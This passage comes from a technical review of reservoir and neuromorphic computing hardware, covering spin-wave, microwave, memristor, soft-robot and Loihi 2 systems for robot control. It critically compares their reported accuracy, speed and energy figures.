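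Namiki, Nishioka and colleagues (2024) made the crystal adjustable in a later version, described in *Iono–Magnonic Reservoir Computing With Chaotic Spin Wave Interference Manipulated by Ion‐Gating*. They covered it with a solid that conducts hydrogen ions and applied up to 2.8 volts. The voltage drives ions into the crystal's surface, which weakens its magnetisation there and shifts the spin waves' frequency by about 1.6%. One crystal can then act as several slightly different reservoirs, but each setting requires another run, as in Nakane and colleagues' simulation with three magnetic fields. The error fell by 23% on the first equation and by 47% on NARMA-2.

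Other laboratories have measured spin-wave reservoirs. In *A magnonic-optoelectronic reservoir for physical reservoir computing*, Ustinov, Tatsenko and colleagues (2026) put a garnet film in a loop that was partly electronic and partly optical. Their measurements on memory and parity tasks agreed well with their numerical model.

### Reading the spectrum instead of the waveform

Fast waves are expensive to measure. If a new input arrives every 5 nanoseconds, there are two obvious ways to get many numbers out of each response. One is to sample the voltage very often. The NIMS oscilloscope took 12.5 billion samples a second, or about 62 per input, and a compact device would need precisely timed sampling circuits to do the same. The other is to split the response into its frequencies. But telling apart two frequencies that differ by Δf takes a time of roughly

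T ≈ 1/Δf

so a window of 5 nanoseconds can only separate frequencies about 0.2 gigahertz apart. A finer spectrum means slower computing.

In *Spectral dynamics reservoir computing for high-speed hardware-efficient neuromorphic processing*, Chen, Iguchi and colleagues at NIMS (2026) asked whether a blurred spectrum might be good enough. They used a garnet crystal with one launching antenna and seven detectors, and split each detector's signal among eight filters, giving 56 measurements per input. The filters passed different, partly overlapping bands between about 1.5 and 2.5 gigahertz. A diode after each filter turned the rapid oscillation into a slowly changing voltage that followed its strength. Each channel needs only one value every 5 nanoseconds, or 200 million a second, which is far easier to record than 12.5 billion.

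One test was parity, in which the readout must determine whether the last K bits contain an even or odd number of ones. With K = 2 this is exclusive-or, and larger values need more memory and more nonlinearity. The score is the sum of the results for successive values of K. With 140 measurements each, software versions of the filters scored 3.48 and ordinary sampling of the same waves scored 1.96. The real filters scored 3.31 with 56 measurements. Their error on NARMA-2 was 0.0068, lower than that of either earlier crystal.

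The group also used the method to identify speakers by voice. Five women each said the ten digits ten times. The researchers trained the system on 400 of the recordings, tested it on the other 100, and repeated this for twenty random splits.

| Method | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| No reservoir | 31.2% |
| Crystal, ordinary sampling | 63.8% |
| Crystal, filters in software | 87.5% |
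| Crystal, real filters and diodes | 98.0% |

Guessing would give 20%. The crystal greatly improves on the baseline in the first row. The last three rows are for the same crystal, so much of the gain came from the electronics. Chen and colleagues suggest that the diodes added nonlinearity and memory, at least on NARMA-2. They checked that the filters and diodes had limited ability without the crystal, so the spin waves also contributed.

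Part of each pulse leaked directly from the launching antenna to the detectors as an electromagnetic wave rather than a spin wave. The group got the best results at a magnetic field of around 190 millitesla, where the spin waves' frequencies match those of this leakage. The leakage gives the readout an immediate, nearly linear copy of the input, and the spin waves add the nonlinear part.

### Sound and spin waves in one device

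A team led from TU Dortmund had earlier combined spin waves with sound. In *On-chip phonon-magnon reservoir for neuromorphic computing*, Yaremkevich, Scherbakov and colleagues (2023) stacked thin layers of two semiconductors to guide sound along the chip and covered them with a grooved magnetic film. Phonons and magnons are the quanta of sound and spin waves, respectively.

A laser pulse heats a spot 2 micrometres wide, and the sudden expansion launches a packet of sound. The packet contains 22 main vibrations with frequencies of 16.5 to 18 gigahertz. Each travels at its own speed, so the packet changes shape as it moves. The vibrations strain the magnetic film and set off spin waves in it. A second laser, about 20 micrometres away, detects the spin waves because they slightly rotate the polarisation of the reflected light. The researchers set the magnetic field to 170 millitesla, where the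 sound and spin waves have matching frequencies and interact most strongly. Moving the first laser by 125 nanometres changed the signal noticeably.

The task was to recognise six symbols (L, −, O, +, T and Z) that the laser drew point by point on a three-by-three grid. The system identified L, − and O with 100% accuracy, and +, T and Z with 84 to 86%, mostly because it confused those three with one another. The average accuracy across the six symbols is about 92%. Yaremkevich and colleagues also report an accuracy of 99.7%, which they infer from the error during training, but the per-symbol results are the better guide.

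The measurement method, readout and test data all weaken the result. The researchers measured each point of a symbol separately and added the signals in software, so waves from different points never met in the chip. The software then reduced each total to three statistics and passed them to a small neural network trained by backpropagation, a more powerful readout than a weighted sum. The researchers also made 2,000 examples of each symbol by recombining pieces of ten measured sets, and only then split these examples between training and testing, so a test example could contain the same measurements as the training examples.

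The evidence that the waves carried the information is stronger. When the team filtered out frequencies from 15 to 20 gigahertz, which include the main vibrations, the network could no longer reliably tell the symbols apart. The team collected the ten sets on three days and completely restarted the equipment each day, so the signals were fairly repeatable.

### A microwave chip on ordinary silicon

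Cornell's microwave neural network is much closer to a product, because a commercial factory made it with a standard 45-nanometre silicon process. It occupies 0.088 square millimetres (Govind, Anderson and colleagues, 2025, *An integrated microwave neural network for broadband computation and communication*).

The chip has four waveguides, which are paths along which microwaves travel and reflect. One contains diodes whose ability to store charge depends on the voltage across them, so strong waves change how the waveguide responds. Transistors replace the energy the waves lose. Without an input signal, the circuit oscillates at a comb of frequencies spaced 80 megahertz apart and centred near 12.5 gigahertz. An incoming signal distorts the comb, and the readout is a weighted sum of the power at 625 frequencies.

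Switches connect the waveguides in a repeating 32-bit pattern, and changing the pattern changes what the chip computes. Training therefore involves both fitting the readout and trying different patterns.

Govind and colleagues report that their chip identified which of eleven encoding methods a wireless signal used with around 88% accuracy, though their comparison table gives 87.4%. Three digital networks in the same table scored 88 to 91%, using between 100,000 and 6.5 million parameters, compared with fewer than 7,000 in the chip's readout. The signals were clean, with about 63 times the power of the noise, and the chip's result is for the best of 13 switching patterns.

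The chip did less well at logic. It got NAND, one of the simplest digital operations, right about 85% of the time at best, and counted the ones in a 32-bit sequence correctly 81% of the time. An ordinary logic circuit practically never gets these wrong. The chip was better at finding a short sequence of bits in high-speed data. On this task, the researchers compared it with a linear readout of the raw bits, and the chip was more accurate at every sequence length they tried, by 10 percentage points for six-bit sequences.

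### Time and power outside the waves

*Metrics for spin-based computing*, a 2025 review, presents energy efficiency as a main advantage of spin-based hardware. But in the experiments above, supporting equipment, rather than the waves themselves, accounted for most of the time and probably most of the power.

| Device | The waves or chip alone | Getting a result | Equipment outside | Total power |
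|---|---|---|---|---|
| Namiki and colleagues, 2022 | tens of nanoseconds | average of 500 runs | pulse generator, amplifiers, oscilloscope, electromagnet | not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | 5 nanoseconds per input | detectors read one after another | pulse generator, amplifiers, oscilloscope | not reported |
| Yaremkevich and colleagues | about 10 nanowatts of sound | about 2 minutes per point | two lasers, positioning equipment, computer | not reported |
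| Govind and colleagues | under 200 milliwatts | average over many cycles, time not reported | pattern generators, spectrum analysers, computer | reported for the chip only |

The phonon device has the widest gap between quoted and actual energy use. Each laser pulse carries 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules, of which only about 10⁻¹⁶ joules become useful sound. The signal is so weak that the team averaged ten billion pulses for every point. They estimate that a symbol takes about 5 microjoules, but acknowledge that this counts only the sound. The first laser emits 50 milliwatts, so it delivers 6 joules of light in the two minutes each point takes, or 30 joules for a five-point symbol. That is six million times the quoted figure, without counting the second laser or the electricity that both lasers consume. Yaremkevich and colleagues propose launching the sound electrically instead. Filters in phones convert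 up to 90% of the electrical energy into sound at a few gigahertz, and prototypes above 10 gigahertz convert several per cent.

*Local information processing capacity* (November 2026) gives enough detail to estimate the energy of the input pulses for a similar garnet crystal. The crystal receives pulses of up to 0.3 volts, which an amplifier raises to about 5 volts. In a standard 50-ohm cable, that is half a watt for less than a nanosecond, or about 0.3 nanojoules for the strongest pulse. The researchers again averaged 500 runs, which raises the total for that pulse to 0.16 microjoules. Two such pulses would therefore use more energy than the microcontroller in the earlier comparison, which needed 0.25 microjoules to run its smallest complete control network. The pulse estimate excludes the energy used by the amplifiers, generator and oscilloscope.

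Cornell's figure is the most useful of the four because it covers a whole working circuit. The oscillators use 160 of the 200 milliwatts. The figure excludes the instruments that supplied the signals and switching patterns and measured the spectrum, and it also excludes the digital readout. When the task was to track simulated aircraft by radar, this readout was itself a deep neural network. Govind and colleagues have made a version that measures the spectrum on the chip, but they give no results for it.

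### Requirements for an on-board processor

Namiki and colleagues' chip is fast enough for a robot. They left 4 microseconds between runs, so 500 runs of a short pulse train take about 2 milliseconds. That is more than 50,000 times longer than the waves themselves take, but still much faster than the BatDeck drone's ultrasonic sensor.

The energy per reading depends on how long the device stays on. If a robot takes 30 readings a second and leaves Cornell's oscillators running, they use 5.3 millijoules per reading, over a thousand times as much as the largest network on that microcontroller. They would use far less if they switched on only for each reading. For the wireless task, the readout used 625 frequencies spaced 0.8 megahertz apart across a 500-megahertz band, and by the formula above, separating them takes at least 1.25 microseconds. The oscillators would use 0.2 microjoules in that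 time, which is competitive with the microcontroller. This assumes that they start and settle almost instantly and that the readout uses no energy, so a real device would use more.

Like the simulated disc, the garnet crystals work much faster than the signals they would process. Chen and colleagues represented each recording by 10,000 data points. If each took 5 nanoseconds, as in their benchmark tests, a whole word would pass through the crystal in 50 microseconds, while a person takes perhaps half a second to say it. A robot would have to store the word digitally and replay it 10,000 times faster. Slower devices would reduce this mismatch. In *Implementation of reservoir computing using coupled microelectromechanical drum resonators via sideband-pumped phonon–cavity*, Farah, Flis and colleagues (2026) built a reservoir from two tiny drums that vibrate at megahertz frequencies, and they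 point out that such resonators could sense and compute in the same device.

A robot could use much simpler electronics than a laboratory does, because it doesn't need a generator that can produce any waveform. Chen and colleagues' filters and diodes are a step toward such electronics. But reading all seven detectors at once with their design would take 56 filters, 56 diodes and 14 amplifiers. Assuming each amplifier used 0.2 watts, the amplifiers alone would need 2.8 watts.

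The spin-wave devices also need a steady magnetic field. A permanent magnet could supply it without using power, but magnets weaken as they warm up. If the magnet lost 0.1% of its strength per degree, a 20-degree rise in the robot's temperature would reduce a field of 190 millitesla by about 4 millitesla. That would lower the spin waves' frequency by about 0.1 gigahertz, more than the full width of the narrowest filters in Chen and colleagues' device, and the trained weights would no longer match the device. Namiki and colleagues kept their crystal within one degree of 22 °C. An outdoor robot would need a magnet that compensates for temperature, or separate sets of weights for different temperatures.

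The clearest use for wave-based chips is with sensors whose signals are already fast, such as radar. There, a chip could replace some of the high-speed converters that digital processing requires, and its speed would be useful. The Oxford car's task of recognising a few obstacle situations doesn't involve such fast signals, at least as Indaco describes it.

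## Robots run by other brain-inspired hardware

In 2025 engineers at the University of Michigan used networks of thin semiconductor channels to steer a small rover and to balance a lever with a drone motor. *Nanoelectronics-enabled reservoir computing hardware for real-time robotic controls* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2025) describes both trials. As with the Oxford car, a reservoir controlled a physical machine in a closed loop. The Michigan article also lists the electronics around the reservoir, which makes it easier to see how much the reservoir itself contributed.

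### A controller made of memristors

The channels are memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the voltages recently applied to them. They are made of bismuth selenide about 15 nanometres thick and form a grid like the one for noughts and crosses. One terminal receives the sensor reading as a voltage, and the readout uses the voltages at five others. These outputs respond nonlinearly and return to rest at different rates, which gives the network a fading memory. A simpler, cross-shaped network had three nearly identical outputs, so it offered few independent measurements.

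It is less clear how much of this memory lasts long enough to help a robot. The group demonstrated it with a square wave that repeated 18,000 times a second, and the outputs relaxed during pauses of about 33 microseconds. A moving target's position changes over tenths of a second. When the input was the rover's signal, some outputs peaked about 0.1 seconds after others, which suggests a slower memory as well. However, the group's power estimate assumed ten readings a second, and at that rate the lag is a single reading.

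The group trained the readout to copy a PID controller, the standard feedback program in industry. If e is the error, such as the target's distance from the middle of the camera image, the controller's output is

K₁e + K₂ × (sum of the errors so far) + K₃ × (latest change in e)

where K₁, K₂ and K₃ are constants that an engineer chooses. The first term corrects the present error, the second removes an offset that persists, and the third damps the motion.

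For the rover, a researcher waved a red card in front of the camera while an ordinary PID controller steered. The group recorded the card's position and the steering commands, then fed the positions into the memristor network as voltages between 0 and 5 volts. They fitted the readout's weights to turn the network's five outputs into the recorded commands. With the trained readout steering, the rover followed the card smoothly. On a 60-second sample, its commands differed from the PID controller's by a normalised error of 0.11. The article does not say whether this sample was also part of the training data.

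In the second trial, a propeller had to raise one end of a lever from 37.5° to 90° and hold it there. Both the reservoir and the PID controller took about 8 seconds to settle. The normalised error between the two runs was 1.25, which the group calls "reasonably good". On the usual scale, always guessing the average scores 1, so 1.25 would be poor. However, the runs took place outdoors in different gusts, so even two runs of the same PID controller would have differed. Without knowing the error between two such runs, the score means little. The equal settling times are better evidence that the reservoir worked.

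The reservoir replaced a digital PID controller, which needs three multiplications and a few additions per command. The readout multiplies five voltages by five weights, so the digital electronics still had at least as much arithmetic to do. The article reports no baseline in which the readout received the card's position directly, so it is unclear how much the network contributed. A readout with that input would probably have reproduced a good part of the steering, since the first PID term is just a multiple of the error.

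The rover also depended on a laptop, which received video from the rover's camera by radio and used software to locate the red card. A converter turned the card's position into a voltage for the network, and an Arduino, a small microcontroller board, measured the network's five outputs. The laptop then calculated their weighted sum and sent the resulting command to the rover by radio. The lever worked without a laptop. An Arduino calculated its angle from a motion sensor, applied the weights and controlled the motor, and the memristor network operated between two of these steps.

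### The 12.5-microwatt figure

The Michigan group puts the reservoir's power at no more than 12.5 microwatts. This is a calculation from a measured current, using

P = I × V × N × t × f

with a current I of 5 microamps per output, a voltage V of 5 volts, N = 5 outputs, a pulse length t of 1 millisecond and f = 10 readings a second. Those values actually multiply to 1.25 microwatts, a tenth of the published figure. A rate of 100 readings a second would give 12.5. The formula also assumes that the network draws current for only a hundredth of the time. If the converter kept its voltage on between readings, as the description of the trials suggests, the same current would mean 125 microwatts.

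At ten readings a second, these three figures equal 0.125, 1.25 and 12.5 microjoules per reading. The microcontroller in the earlier comparison with the water tank ran complete control networks using 0.25 to 3.67 microjoules per calculation. The memristor network therefore has no clear energy advantage, even before counting the converter and the readout. The US National Science Foundation's database also gives a figure of about 10 microwatts, under the title *Nanoelectronics-enabled reservoir computing hardware for real-time robotic controls*, but that entry records the same study and is not a second measurement.

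The group compares its network's 12.5 microwatts with about 5 milliwatts for a PID program on an Arduino, 400 times as much. But both trials with the reservoir also used an Arduino, and the rover trial used a laptop as well. The network would save that power only if the Arduino could be left out. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing the software readout with a second kind of memristor that holds its resistance permanently. The circuit would then compute the sum, as it would with the masks suggested earlier for the water tank.

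The speed comparison also calls for caution. The network responds in 0.055 microseconds, while one loop of the PID program took about 6 milliseconds. But the PID figure covers the program's whole loop, and the reservoir's commands also had to pass through a converter and an Arduino. The lever's settling times were equal, as one would expect if the motor and the rest of the electronics limited its speed.

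The Michigan group reports on its device's repeatability, which Indaco does not do for the water tank. The device still worked after hundreds of trials over several weeks. If its resistance drifted, recalculating the readout weights from the stored data took a few seconds. The network added noise, reducing the ratio of signal power to noise power from about 15,000 at the input to about 1,500 at an output.

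### Robots that compute with their own bodies

Several groups have used a soft robot's own body as the reservoir, rather than adding a part such as the tank or the memristor network. The body bends, springs back and passes movements from one end to the other.

One clear example is Kitty, a four-legged robot that Zhao, Nakajima and colleagues (2013) presented in *Spine dynamics as a computational resource in spine-driven quadruped locomotion*. Its spine is a chain of soft silicone blocks, with force sensors that record how the spine is squeezed and stretched. A weighted sum of the sensor values produces the motor commands. *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots*, a review by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), explains how the weights are trained.

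It begins in open loop, which means that the readout does not yet control anything. The motors follow a ready-made gait, a repeating list of commands d(t). The spine bends in response, and the sensors record a list of forces x(t) at each moment. Linear regression then finds a table of weights W such that

Wx(t) ≈ d(t + 1)

The readout should predict the gait's next command from the current forces in the spine. It is calculated like any other readout, with the ready-made gait supplying the correct answers.

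To close the loop, the engineers disconnect the ready-made gait and send the readout's own output to the motors:

next command = Wx(t)

Each command moves the robot, which changes the forces in its spine, and those forces determine the next command. The robot can keep walking without a stored list of movements because the rhythm comes from the body and the weights together.

A close fit in open loop doesn't guarantee a stable gait, because once the loop is closed, errors feed back into the spine, as they can in the flowing film's forecasts. Zhao and colleagues tested the gait's stability by putting extra loads on the robot. The abstract reports that Kitty returned fully to its normal gait once they removed the loads, but not how well it walked while loaded.

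Changing the gait requires only a different W. The group trained separate sets of weights for bounding, trotting and turning, and the spine stayed the same. With ten force sensors and four commands, for example, each gait would be a table of 40 numbers, and switching gaits would mean loading a different table. Wang and colleagues describe the four commands as going to motors in the legs, but Zhao and colleagues call the robot "spine-driven" and describe the spine as actuated, so the review's description may be simplified.

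Kitty has a stronger case for saving energy than the Oxford car. Its spine has to bend for the robot to walk, so using it as a reservoir takes little extra energy beyond what the sensors and readout use, whereas the water in the Oxford tank moves only to compute. But Kitty's task was to produce a rhythm, and its sensors measured forces inside its own body, so it could detect a wall only by touching it. Wang and colleagues recommend physical computing for tasks closely tied to the body and conventional electronics for tasks at a distance, such as avoiding obstacles by vision. If they are right, a physical reservoir has little natural advantage in the task the Oxford group chose.

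Soft-body reservoirs also need some electronics to calculate the weighted sum. Wang and colleagues suggest an analogue adding circuit, which would replace the processor but still need a power supply. They consider all the robots in their review proofs of concept and name repeatability, noise and the growing number of sensors and wires as the main obstacles.

The review also covers a four-legged robot that walks without electronics. Three soft valves are connected in a ring, and after a short delay each puts out low pressure when it receives high pressure, and high when it receives low. Because the number of valves is odd, the ring never settles. High pressure at the first valve travels around the ring and switches that valve to low, and the low pressure then switches it back to high. The ring therefore turns a steady supply from a small tank into a sequence of pulses that swings the legs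 in turn. Another valve reverses the sequence by swapping two of the connections, so the robot can back away when it meets an obstacle. The robot has no readout to train, so it isn't a reservoir computer, and a new gait would probably require new plumbing.

### What makes a good soft reservoir

Two 2026 studies looked at how to design a soft robot's body for computing instead of using the body it already had. In *Towards Effective Physical Reservoir Computing with a Pneumatic Soft Robot*, Hebbal Manjunath, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a fabric arm that bends when air inflates parts of it. Five air pouches along one side each had a pressure sensor, and the readout estimated the arm's bending angle from the five pressures. The group ran 36 trials of 200 seconds each, half with the pouches connected to one another and half with each pouch sealed.

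Sealing the pouches cut the median error from 0.842 to 0.148, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. Air flowing between connected pouches evens out their pressures, so five sensors give nearly the same reading. In one representative trial, a single shared pattern accounted for about 99% of the variation. The connected pouches responded more strongly to bending, but this did not make up for their readings being so similar.

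Inflating the connected pouches to three times the resting pressure made them even more alike and raised the median error from 0.560 to 1.002, no better than guessing the average. With sealed pouches, two well-placed sensors gave most of the benefit and three gave nearly all of it. In the water tank, a few well-chosen points might likewise do as well as a whole camera image.

The result is less general than it looks because the readout was scored only on new repetitions of a familiar movement, and because software supplied part of the memory. The arm repeated the same movement every 10 seconds, and the readout trained on the first 70% of each trial and was scored on the rest. It also received the last 20 readings from each sensor. The arm's pressure regulators followed fixed patterns and did not use the estimate, while an Arduino, several converters and a computer handled the signals. Still,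 both designs had the same software, so the gap between them must come from the pouches.

In the other study, done entirely in simulation, Visentin and colleagues adjusted the physical properties of soft arms until the arms moved as much as possible like a good software reservoir. This improved results on classification and forecasting by an average of 33.7% compared with untuned arms. None of the tasks involved navigation. The arms were also driven by two digital neural networks, each with two layers of 64 artificial neurons, while the largest reservoir had only 15 coordinates. Researchers building a physical version would have to show that the arms save more computation than the networks add.

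### Spiking neurons on a digital chip

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 takes a different approach to imitating the brain. It is a digital chip, and its artificial neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes. In the basic model, each neuron has a current u and a voltage v, which the chip updates at every time step:

u(t) = (1 − p) u(t − 1) + input

v(t) = (1 − q) v(t − 1) + u(t)

Here p and q are small numbers that make old input fade. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike to the neurons connected to it and resets v to zero. Neurons don't spike without input, so in principle only the parts of the chip receiving input do any work. Designers can train any of the connections, unlike in a reservoir computer.

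In *The More the Merrier*, Eames, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used Loihi 2 for a robot arm that has to find the right socket among four and plug in a connector. About 30,000 neurons on two or three chips pick out one socket in the camera image, identify it, keep track of those already rejected, and steer the arm towards the correct one. The camera is event-driven, meaning each pixel responds only to changes in brightness. A motionless scene would produce no signal, so the group attached a small vibrator to the camera.

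The group tested the system in three parts, and no test combined the full network, a real Loihi 2 and a moving arm.

The first test ran the full network on real chips, with recorded camera data and no robot. The network output movement commands in the right directions, such as down and to the right when the socket was in the lower right of the image. It used 0.88 watts, including 0.67 watts for computation. Eames and colleagues describe this power use as in the "milli Watt regime", and in one place as "sub-milli Watt", but it is close to a full watt.

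Each time step took 88 milliseconds, but the neurons needed many steps to reach a decision. The network usually took 5 to 6 seconds to identify the first socket, using about 5 joules at 0.88 watts. If that socket was the wrong one, finding and identifying another took a further 7 to 9 seconds. These delays are tolerable for a stationary socket, but the Oxford car would have hit its obstacle by then.

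In the second test, a simulated arm worked with software that imitated the chip. It reached the correct socket in 68% of 250 trials, where touching the edge of the socket counted as success. The third test used a real arm. Software again imitated the chips for vision and steering, and ordinary software cropped the image. A real Loihi 1, the previous generation of the chip, handled the final insertion by feel. The summary of results gives a 70% success rate for insertion, although the text says it "consistently" succeeded. The whole movement took about a minute.

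Results on the chip were also hard to repeat, because the software distributes the neurons over it slightly differently each time. This shifts the timing of the spikes and sometimes changes the network's behaviour. The group had to adjust 104 settings, mostly by trial and error, which is much less convenient than fitting a readout in a single calculation.

### A simulated space robot

In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Robot Control with Intel's Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Hardware*, Stewart, Leontie and colleagues (2025) connected a real Loihi 2 in closed loop to a simulation of Astrobee, a free-flying robot that works inside the International Space Station. An ordinary neural network first learned to control the simulated robot by trial and error. It takes 12 numbers that describe the robot's speed and its distance and rotation from the goal, and returns six that set the forces and torques.

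The group then converted the network so that each neuron sends only changes in its value. Each neuron stores the last value it sent, r, and compares it with its current value, x. If the two differ by more than 0.1, it sends x − r and updates r. Otherwise it sends nothing. This applies the idea behind Oxford's event-driven operation to each neuron separately.

Loihi 2 used 0.013 joules per decision, about a seventeenth of the 0.217 joules that a graphics processor (GPU) needed for the original network. It was also slightly faster, at 4.3 milliseconds against 4.9. But it flew much less accurately:

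| Manoeuvre | Final position error, GPU | Final position error, Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move straight by 0.5 m | 0.02 m | 0.20 m |
| Random position and rotation | 0.06 m | 0.40 m |

A final error of 20 centimetres is large for a half-metre movement. Stewart and colleagues think small errors from the conversion and from rounding numbers accumulated. The energy comparison is therefore between a controller that reached its goal and one that often stopped well short of it.

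The graphics processor is also a weak baseline. It is a large desktop card, which the group used because the simulator requires one. The network has only 5,248 weights, not counting constants, and a similar controller has already flown the real Astrobee on its ordinary onboard processor. The largest control network on the earlier microcontroller used about 3,500 times less energy than Loihi 2 did here. This ratio is rough because the networks and tasks differ, and the Loihi board held eight chips when the network needed only one. Larger networks might suit Loihi 2 better, as Stewart and colleagues expect.

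Neuromorphic chips have also controlled physical robots. Stewart and colleagues describe earlier work by DeWolf and others in which a network on Loihi 1 produced the torque commands for a real robot arm that opened a cabinet door and a drawer in a kitchen.

### A robot dog and living neurons

In 2026 Honda and Cortical Labs, a company that grows human neurons on electrode chips, used cultured neurons to guide a robot dog. Living cells need electronics to turn sensor readings into electrical pulses, detect the cells' own pulses and convert those into movements. They also need warmth, nutrients and waste removal, and a fair energy figure would include the equipment that provides these.

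Living neurons also change their connections as they are used. This lets a culture learn, but a readout trained one day may not work the next.

### The systems side by side

The power figures below cover different parts of each system, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. The table leaves out the robot dog and lists only the electronics that the sources mention.

| Source | Computing medium | Task | Test | Power | Remaining electronics |
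|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indaco | Water waves | Avoid obstacles | Physical car | Not stated | Actuators, LED, camera, control electronics |
| Chen and colleagues, Michigan | Memristor network | Follow a red card | Physical rover | 12.5 microwatts, calculated for the reservoir only | Camera, converter, Arduino, laptop |
| Chen and colleagues, Michigan | Memristor network | Balance a lever | Physical lever and motor | Same calculated figure | Motion sensor, converter, Arduino, motor controller |
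| Zhao and colleagues | Silicone spine | Walk with three gaits | Physical robot | Not stated | Force sensors, motors; readout hardware not stated |
| Wang and colleagues | Ring of air valves | Walk and reverse | Physical robot | Not stated | None |
| Hebbal Manjunath and colleagues | Air pouches | Estimate bending angle | Physical arm, estimate not used for control | Not stated | Pressure sensors and regulators, converters, Arduino, computer |
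| Visentin and colleagues | Soft arms | Classify and forecast data | Simulation | Not stated | Digital controller, conversion step and readout |
| Eames and colleagues | Loihi 2 | Find a socket and steer towards it | Real chips, recorded data, no robot | 0.88 watts, measured | Equipment to load the data and read the output |
| Eames and colleagues | Imitated Loihi 2, with Loihi 1 for insertion | Insert a plug | Physical arm | Not stated | Camera, force sensor, computer |
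| Stewart and colleagues | Loihi 2 | Fly to a set position | Real chip, simulated robot | 0.013 joules per decision, measured | Host computer for simulation and number conversion |
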